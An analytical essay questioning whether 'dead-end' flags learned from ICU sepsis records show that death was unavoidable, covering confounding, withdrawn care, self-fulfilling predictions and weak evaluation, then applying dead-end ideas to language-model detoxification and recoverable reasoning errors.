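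A higher AUC does not guarantee a more useful alarm either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examined a sepsis warning system using records from eight New York hospitals and accounted for how many alerts staff could handle. An algorithm with a higher AUC could make the whole system less effective, even when each algorithm used the best threshold for the available staff.

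## Whether patient records can show that death was unavoidable

In a true dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1, but DeD red-flags a patient's state when the median of the 25 estimated treatment values is −0.25 or lower and the recovery network also flags it. Many flagged states would therefore not be dead-ends, even if the estimates were exact.

Fatemi and colleagues say that the patients who had a red flag 48 hours before death had "entered unavoidable dead-end trajectories". There were about five such patients, but up to six survivors also had a red flag 48 hours before their records ended.

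### From −1 to −0.25

The median can hide a treatment that works. The three invented patients below would all get a red flag from exact values.

| Patient | Risk of death with 12 of the treatments | Risk with the other 13 | Median Q_D | V_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| B | 30% | 30% | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| C | 100% | 100% | −1 | −1 |

Only C is in a dead-end. A has a 98% chance of survival with the right treatment.

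The median also gives a lot of weight to treatments with little evidence. If doctors use only five of the 25 treatments for patients in a state, at least eight of the 13 low estimates needed for a flag are for treatments that nobody in that state received. These estimates could be too high or too low. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 warning that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The treatments doctors usually give these patients have consistently poor results, while rare treatments can have high but noisy estimates.

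Oversampling deaths moves the estimates further from the true risks. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that a fatal step counts six times as much as any other. If 5.3% of patients in some state die at the next step whatever the treatment, and the rest recover, the D-network would learn a value of −0.25 and the R-network a value of 0.75. These values are just enough for a red flag, even though the 5.3% risk is lower than the whole group's death rate of 9.6%.

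Fatemi and colleagues point out that Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values has the opposite effect. They do not measure either error, so there is no reason to assume that the two cancel out.

### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Even perfectly calibrated estimates could mislead if doctors know something that the records omit. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's risk of death, and doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill, which the records do not show.

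| Patients | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Number who get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 60% | 90 of 100 |
| Less ill | 10% | 5% | 10 of 100 |

Overall, 54.5% of the patients who get the drug die, compared with 17% of those who do not. A network that cannot tell the two groups apart would learn that the drug more than triples the risk of death. At a threshold of −0.25, DeD would flag giving the drug but not withholding it. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

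Killian and colleagues acknowledge in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that recorded decisions often depend on such information, and give patients' lifestyle and insurance status as examples. Their penalty on rare treatments does not solve this problem. A study of steroids in several hospitals, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, uses the same kind of penalty and warns that it cannot remove the bias that comes from how doctors select treatments.

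Missing information also makes patients in different states look the same. If half the patients with identical records are beyond help and the other half are certain to recover with the right care, the exact value for that record is −0.5, which is correct as an average for the group but wrong for each patient.

### Treatments that are not on the list

DeD covers only 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Doctors also treat sepsis with antibiotics and by draining or removing the source of the infection. The steroid study names both as factors its records may not fully capture.

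Even an exact value of −1 would therefore mean only that no dose of fluids and vasopressors could save the patient if the rest of the care continued as in the records.

The data also only partly show when patients were treated. Fatemi and colleagues cite evidence that several interventions reduce deaths from sepsis when given within 10 to 180 minutes of suspected onset. But they group the data into four-hour steps, so a dose given in the first ten minutes of a step looks the same as one given three hours later.

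### Deaths after doctors withdraw care

Some deaths in the records follow a decision to stop treatment. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 52% of the patients who died in intensive care. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) cite a range of 0% to 84% for the share of deaths that follow withdrawal.

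Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and each would have a 25% chance of survival if treatment continued. Doctors think the outlook is hopeless and withdraw care from 80 of them, who all die. Of the other 20, five survive on average. The records show a 95% death rate, although the lowest achievable risk of death is at most 75%. If doctors had withdrawn care from all 100, the records would show a 100% death rate.

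In principle, Q_D handles this problem well because it assumes the best action at every step. If "withdraw care" were one of the actions, it would have a value of −1 and continued treatment a value of −0.75, so V_D would correctly be −0.75.

But withdrawal is not one of DeD's 25 treatments. The record ends, and training attributes the death to the dose the patient received in the last step. If a patient was on a high dose of vasopressor when the family agreed to stop treatment, training assigns the −1 to that dose. The extra samples of deaths come from these last steps, so they reinforce the error.

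*Mortality prediction models, causal effects, and end-of-life decision making* (Maley, Wanis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a patient's predicted risk of death from the risk if treatment continues. A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the second risk. In the paper's example, an ordinary prediction model would put the risk at 95%, but the risk if treatment continues is 75%.

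Fatemi and colleagues cite Maley and colleagues when contrasting supervised learning with their own value functions. The contrast holds for exact values, but not for networks trained on records that do not distinguish withdrawing treatment from giving it.

*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) suggests a partial remedy in which doctors see the predicted probability of future interventions next to the risk score. If the display included withdrawal of care, a doctor would see the 95% risk of death together with an 80% chance that care would stop.

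### A model that gives less when patients need more

Ren and Liao looked for signs of withdrawal of treatment in the behaviour of models trained on MIMIC-III, the database that Fatemi and colleagues used. Guidelines recommend using lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock, to guide treatment. But patients with very high lactate are also more likely to move to comfort care, and their doses then fall. The database has no label for this change in the purpose of care.

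Ren and Liao trained one model, MedDT, to imitate doctors' doses, with each patient's earlier treatments among its inputs. A second model did not have earlier treatments as inputs and was trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. They then changed only the lactate values in the test records. As lactate rose, the second model increased its overall dose of fluids and vasopressors by about 10%. MedDT's dose fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels before partly recovering.

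MedDT nevertheless did better on both standard measures. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was less than a seventh of the other model's, and its estimated policy value was slightly higher.

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to withdrawn care. This is plausible, but without labels for comfort care, they could not remove those patients and see whether the pattern disappeared. The models differ in their training as well as their inputs, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. Changing lactate alone may also create unrealistic patients, because other measurements would normally change with it. The experiment supports the claim that the usual scores can miss a dangerous pattern more strongly than the claim that withdrawn care caused this one.

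### Predictions that people make come true

Once doctors withdraw care, nobody can find out whether the patient would have survived. Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication* describes this problem for patients in a coma, where doctors stop treatment because they predict a poor outcome, and the prediction then comes true. Doctors regard the problem as unavoidable, because continuing treatment would keep some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

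A prediction model can make the problem worse while appearing to work well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

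The figures below are invented, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because it has widened the difference between them. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success.

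Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the change here, since the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after it is introduced has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for decisions.

Dead-end flags could be self-fulfilling in this way. If doctors already withdraw care from everyone in a particular state, a model will predict certain death there. If the prediction encourages doctors to keep withdrawing care, everyone in that state will die again. The prediction will look perfect even if continued treatment would have saved a quarter of the patients.

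Conversely, if doctors respond to a flag by treating the patient more intensively and the patient recovers, the flag will look like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes both kinds of loop and says that researchers often overlook the effect of treatment when they develop and validate these models. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) studies a system meant to help doctors decide whether to continue or withdraw life-sustaining therapy.

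### Three arguments for the flags

Fatemi and colleagues first argue that patients who died and patients who survived were alike before the first flag. The way the researchers aligned the patients affects this comparison. Even without that effect, two groups with similar averages could still differ in ways the records omit, such as frailty or a wish not to be resuscitated.

About half of these patients survived, so if the two groups really were alike, the others probably also had a chance when the first flag appeared. Fatemi and colleagues themselves say that the survivors' recovery shows there was still hope at that point. This supports using the flag as a warning, but it is evidence against reading it as a sign that death was unavoidable.

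The second argument is that hospital notes agree with the flags. However, the people who wrote the notes also treated the patients, and their pessimism could have affected how long treatment continued. A flag, a pessimistic note and a death after treatment was withdrawn are therefore weaker evidence together than three independent pieces of evidence would be.

Doctors' pessimism can also be wrong. *Long-term functional outcome data should not in general be used* (Wilson, Hopkins and Brown, 2019) cites a study at one hospital in which over half of the senior intensive care doctors remembered being surprised by a survivor whose life support they had recommended limiting because they expected a poor outcome.

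The third argument is about how hospitals should use the flags. Fatemi and colleagues write that nobody should use DeD in isolation to exclude patients from treatment, and that a flag is a call for immediate attention. This is the right policy, and it would prevent the most obvious misuse. But it doesn't make the flags more accurate, and a flag can still influence a doctor even if it doesn't decide the treatment. The name matters too, because a doctor who hears that a patient is in a "medical dead-end" has a reason to stop, rather than to do more as they would for a patient described as high risk.

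### How well sepsis models survive a change of method

There is little direct evidence on whether DeD's flags would stay the same if researchers prepared the data differently. Most relevant studies test models that recommend treatments. These models use similar records and often the same steps and treatment categories, so DeD probably has the same problems.

The AI Clinician, a 2018 model, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of the model, which found that the learned policy depended on how the researchers had divided patients into states. The analysis also concluded that the policy's apparent superiority over doctors was partly an artefact of the evaluation method.

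Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, prepared four versions of the same patients' records, with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They selected patients with the code that Fatemi and colleagues had used, and built states with the same type of network. The effect of step size depended on the learning setup. Policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall, provided the program used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. Sun and Tang did not test DeD, but their results do not support treating its four-hour steps as a neutral choice.

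Researchers can use a simulator to test how a policy performs in use. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) did this with a grid world and a diabetes simulator. Policies trained on data resampled into regular time steps did significantly worse in use, and standard evaluation from records could fail to detect the drop.

One such evaluation method is weighted importance sampling, which Sun and Tang used. It gives each recorded patient i the weight

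w_i = Π_t π(s_t, a_t) / π_b(s_t, a_t)

where π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' estimated policy. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's choices count for more. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each of a patient's 18 treatments, the weight is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and this one patient can decide the result. Sun and Tang cap the weights, which for a record of 18 steps means a maximum of about 690.

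*EHR-MPC* (2026) notes that these estimates vary a great deal when a policy differs from what doctors do. This is a severe limitation for dead-ends, because a claim that nothing could have helped covers every policy, including those no doctor followed. Using simulated patients avoids this problem, but the results are then only as good as the simulation.

Moving a model to a new setting brings further problems. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive care, could be useful in emergency departments. Ren and Liao cite that study as evidence that such models are hard to move. They also ran their own two models on MIMIC-IV without retraining. MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high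 lactate than for low blood pressure alone, which is the reverse of what a patient in shock needs. But MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, so this test does not show how either model would behave elsewhere.

### Prospective tests

Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to the 2026 review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*. DeD has not had a prospective test, in which researchers follow new patients while the system runs.

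*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes TREWS, an alarm for patients who are developing sepsis. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Some of that difference may reflect which patients got a quick response.

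Another alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in wide use when an independent test found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. A good result for one alarm is therefore weak evidence about another. Neither study shows whether a death was unavoidable, since both systems try to detect sepsis early enough to treat it.

### Evidence that could test the claim

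The most useful external test would include hospitals that withdraw care at different rates. If nearly all flagged patients die where doctors often withdraw care, but many survive where doctors rarely do, the flag does not mark a dead end. Similar death rates across the hospitals would be evidence that it does, provided the patients were otherwise comparable.

Such a test would need many flagged patients. If five patients are flagged and all die, their true chance of survival could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 flagged patients with no survivors. Even then, the limit would apply only to survival under the care they received.

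Researchers can also calculate how much hidden factors would have to matter to change a conclusion. Suppose everyone in a flagged group died, and doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 52% of them. Without further assumptions, full treatment might have saved anywhere from none of the group to 52%. If it could have saved at most one in twenty of the patients who didn't receive it, the upper limit falls to 2.6% of the group. That limit depends on an assumption that doctors can examine and dispute. Researchers could similarly calculate how large an unrecorded difference in severity would have to be to explain why a treatment looks dangerous.

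A simpler check is to leave out patients whose care stopped early. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients with ischaemic stroke* did this and got similar estimates. The researchers could not read the individual reports, so they used a definition from the literature to identify these patients. Leaving them out can introduce a new bias, because doctors tend to withdraw care from the sickest patients.

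Independent doctors could review each case using only the information available at the time of the flag, without knowing the outcome or whether there was a flag. They could list any treatments they would still have tried, including those outside the 25 that DeD considers. If they often found a promising one, that would cast doubt on the claim that these patients had reached a dead-end. If they found none, that would show only that the doctors knew of nothing else worth trying, not that nothing could have worked.

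A trial should test whether the flags help patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls for prospective evaluation with outcomes that focus on safety before such models guide treatment. Researchers could randomly choose which hospital wards see DeD's flags and run the program on the others without showing the flags to staff. They should compare survival and the rate of withdrawal, not just the accuracy of the flags. If withdrawals and deaths both rose on the wards with visible flags, the system would be doing harm even if its predictions became more accurate.

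A trial could also test a specific treatment in flagged patients who want full care. If the treatment saved some of them, death was avoidable for those patients. If it saved none, the trial would rule out only that treatment, and another might still work.

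## Dead-ends in text generated by language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. Researchers can make a model continue the same unfinished text as often as they like, whereas doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier hour and try another treatment.

Text generation can be modelled as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The policy is the model's token probabilities. Failure is a finished text that a judge rates as toxic or, for a maths problem, one that gives a wrong answer.

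### Capping risky tokens

In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) applied the security condition to toxic text. Their method, rectification, leaves the language model unchanged and uses a second network to limit the model's choice of tokens.

Readers often disagree about whether a text is toxic, so the paper uses a probability threshold instead of requiring that failure be certain. A β-dead-end is a text that will end up toxic with probability at least β. If a token leads to one, the model may choose it with probability at most 1 − β. As before, a policy meets the condition if it keeps each token's probability at or below 1 + Q_D.

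The failure signal comes from a classifier trained on labelled online comments. The reward is −1 if the classifier rates a finished text as more likely toxic than not, and 0 otherwise. To collect texts, Cao, Fatemi and colleagues took the first 11 tokens of many online comments and used a language model to generate ten continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They kept only the most toxic and the least toxic continuations for each comment, which left 312,000 texts. They trained a value network on these texts, using a modified version of GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters.

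Q-learning would use the best next token in its target. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues instead use the token a′ that came next in the recorded text, an update known as SARSA:

target for Q_D(s, a) = r + Q_D(s′, a′)

They clip the last term to between −1 and 0. They make the change because most of the vocabulary never follows a given text in the data, so the highest estimate is almost always close to 0.

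During writing, the cap on each token is

(1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε)

which rules out any token with an estimated risk of 1 − ε or more. This threshold matters because a language model often spreads its probability over many tokens. With ε = 0, a token that the model would choose 5% of the time is unaffected until its estimated risk exceeds 95%. With ε = 0.3, the cap starts to affect it at 66.5% and rules it out at 70%.

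### Whose risk the network learns

Strict dead-ends are rare in text. In one example from the paper, the prompt describes a cab driver who drives away yelling, and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, continues with a death threat. Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, gave this a 96% probability of being toxic. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues then let GPT-2 XL write the first few words before switching on rectification.

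| Words written before rectification began | Toxicity score of the result |
|---|---|
| none | 2.6% |
| "I'm going" | 1.0% |
| "I'm going to" | 5.4% |
| "I'm going to kill" | 44.1% |

Even the last result is below the 50% threshold for toxicity, and a person could have done better by having the driver kill the headlights.

The model can also end a text while it is still harmless, so the lowest achievable risk is close to 0. A cap based on the exact Q_D would therefore hardly restrict the model until the text contained something that no continuation could make acceptable. A slur might be an example, though a judge who allows quoted slurs could still accept a text that goes on to condemn it.

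Rectification is useful because its SARSA update learns the risk if the text continues the way the recorded texts did, which is different from what Q-learning estimates. The paper attributes Q-learning's near-zero maximum to untried tokens, but a value near zero would also be correct for most texts.

The theory is less clear about which risk defines a β-dead-end. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues include the randomness of later tokens in β, which suggests they mean the risk under the model's own behaviour. But their first theorem uses the optimal value, which assumes the best possible continuation. The theorem holds if β-dead-ends are defined by that continuation, but then it has almost nothing to restrict. If they are defined by the model's behaviour, a cap based on the optimal value is too loose. A second theorem allows a cap based on the risk under any known policy, which is never lower than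 the optimal risk. They use this version, and its stricter cap probably accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity.

The recorded texts don't quite match the model's behaviour either, because only the most and least toxic of ten continuations of each prompt are kept for training. If 10% of the model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, the most toxic of ten is toxic 65% of the time and the least toxic almost never is, so about 33% of the training texts are toxic. If 90% of the continuations are toxic, about 67% of the training texts are. The training data therefore overstates low risks and understates high ones, at least at the start of a text.

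### Toxicity and fluency

Cao, Fatemi and colleagues tested rectification on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and the table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Resampling | 32.2% | 5.3% |
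| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, with resampling | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Resampling means generating up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a classifier rates as almost certainly harmless. On non-toxic prompts, it did slightly better than rectification alone without a value function, but it can require generating four times as much text. Combining the two methods worked best.

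Stricter thresholds reduced toxicity but made the model less fluent. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text more accurately. On Wikipedia text, rectification raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.5 to 17.6 at ε = 0.1 and to 21.6 at ε = 0.3. On an especially difficult set of prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 23.8% at ε = 0.1 and to 10.1% at ε = 0.3. Human judges compared rectification at ε = 0.3 with a method that steers the model with hand-written prompts. They rated rectification's text less toxic in 27% of cases and more toxic in 15%, with no clear difference in grammar or coherence.

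One value network can serve several language models if they share a vocabulary, because its outputs refer to particular tokens. At ε = 0.3, a network trained on GPT-2 XL's continuations reduced the share of toxic continuations by GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) from 53.8% to 4.9%. But its values still describe how GPT-2 XL would continue, so they may be wrong where the two models behave differently. The network also shares the classifier's weaknesses. Only 0.3% of the classifier's training comments were threats, and at ε = 0 rectification reduced GPT-3's rate of threats only from 16.2% to 15.3%.

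Later the same year, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) compared rectification with its own method, RAD. Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods' texts because Perspective API changes over time.

| Method, on GPT-2 Large | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 1.4% | 25.1 |
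| RAD, moderate strength | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |

RAD matched rectification on toxicity with about half the perplexity. Its scoring network is a simple failure predictor, like the one described earlier for patient records. It learns to predict the human toxicity rating of a whole comment from each partial version, without using its own later estimates as targets. RAD also uses different training data and raises the probability of good tokens instead of capping that of bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

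Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, list rectification at 7.9% instead of 1.4% because they use the scores from the original paper. They report that retraining the language model itself by reinforcement learning lowered the figure to 4.4% with a standard algorithm and 0.7% with their own. Both retrained models were trained to improve the Perspective score used in the test, whereas rectification had learned from a separate classifier.

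Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, treat RAD as the state of the art. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but they describe rectification without rerunning it. The results above therefore come from models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era.

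### A limit on needless interventions

A filter based on the model's own risk will sometimes interrupt a text that would have been safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. It defines V as the probability that the finished text will be safe if the model continues as usual. Its filter removes every token that would bring V below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This is rectification's removal rule with c in place of ε and no cap on the remaining tokens.

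With exact values, the filter never makes a safe ending less likely. The V of a text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities, so removing the lowest values cannot lower the average. For the same reason, a text with V of at least c always has an acceptable next token. Einbinder and colleagues assume that some token always remains, and with exact values this can fail only if the prompt's V is already below c.

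They also prove a bound on false alarms. If the model's continuations of every prompt are safe with probability p, the share of safe texts that the filter would have interrupted is at most

c(1 − p) / [(1 − c)p]

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, this is 4.8%. The guarantee can fail when V is learned, so Einbinder and colleagues show how to set the threshold using a separate sample of safe texts.

### Recoverable mistakes in reasoning

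In maths problems, a wrong step is not always a dead-end, because the model can notice it and start again. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (Guo, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution in which the model mistakenly adds hours to minutes, writes that it should re-evaluate, and reaches the correct answer. A wrong step would be a strict dead-end only if some further limit prevented recovery, such as having too few tokens left to write the answer.

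Guo and colleagues study how to learn from failed solutions. A common training method, GRPO, samples several complete solutions to each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Guo and colleagues add a second stage. Their program picks one point, called a pivot, in each failed solution and samples eight new continuations from there. It then trains the model on the differences between those eight.

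A late pivot gives the model practice in places that fresh attempts rarely reach, but the solution may already be beyond repair. The program therefore chooses a pivot at relative depth r, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, with probability proportional to

r² × R(r)

where R(r) is the estimated chance that at least one new continuation will succeed. The program updates R during training using the results of earlier attempts.

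Guo and colleagues checked whether depth is a useful guide to recoverability by sampling eight continuations from each of 6,346 points in 636 failed solutions. They called a point recoverable if at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In their fitted model, the odds of recovery are about 13 times as high at the start of a failed solution as at the end. Depth alone had an AUC of 0.68, so it only weakly predicts whether a particular point is recoverable.

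The method raised a small model's score on grade-school maths problems to 67.7%. GRPO reached 64.1% with eight solutions per problem and 66.2% with 64. Guo and colleagues also trained an agent that answers questions by searching for evidence, treating each round of thinking, searching and reading as a possible pivot. It scored 45.1 on one set of questions, compared with 39.0 for GRPO.

The same sampling could show where an agent's run goes wrong. An agent that only searches a fixed collection of documents is easy to restart from an earlier step, because the text up to that step contains everything needed to continue. An agent that deletes files or sends emails also changes things outside the text, so a fair test has to restore those too. Such an agent can reach a strict dead-end, for example by deleting the only copy of a file it needs.

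The binary search described earlier would find the step at which a run entered a strict dead-end, but it is unreliable when recoverability depends on what the model would actually do. The chance of success can fall after a mistake and rise again when the model corrects it, so there may be no single step that divides the run into recoverable and unrecoverable parts.

### When every continuation fails

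One correct continuation proves that a partial solution is not a dead-end, even if the model only guessed the answer. Eight wrong continuations are much weaker evidence that it is one, because if each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Continuations, all failed | Highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 5% |
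|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 8 | 31% | 66% |
| 32 | 9% | 19% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

A point that Guo and colleagues label unrecoverable could therefore still lead to a correct answer nearly a third of the time. In their experiments, before the extra training, the small model solved 63.8% of the maths problems at least once in 8 attempts and 91.4% at least once in 128. About three-quarters of the problems it failed to solve in 8 attempts were therefore solvable within 128. Those attempts started from the problem itself. Success is probably rarer from the middle of a failed solution, so eight samples would be even less adequate there.

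The dead-end label also depends on which model is sampled. After GRPO training, the model solved 78.7% of problems within 8 attempts, which was more than before training, and 88.4% within 128 attempts, which was fewer. Some problems that the original model could solve within 128 attempts would therefore look impossible if researchers sampled only from the trained one.

A wrong label does little harm when choosing pivots, because the program only loses a chance to practise. Someone testing whether a text is a strict dead-end can look for a success by any available means, such as a stronger model, a hint or a person writing the next line. One success shows that the text is not a dead-end, but if all of these fail, proving that it is one still takes an argument that covers every possible continuation, for example that the correct answer is longer than the space left.
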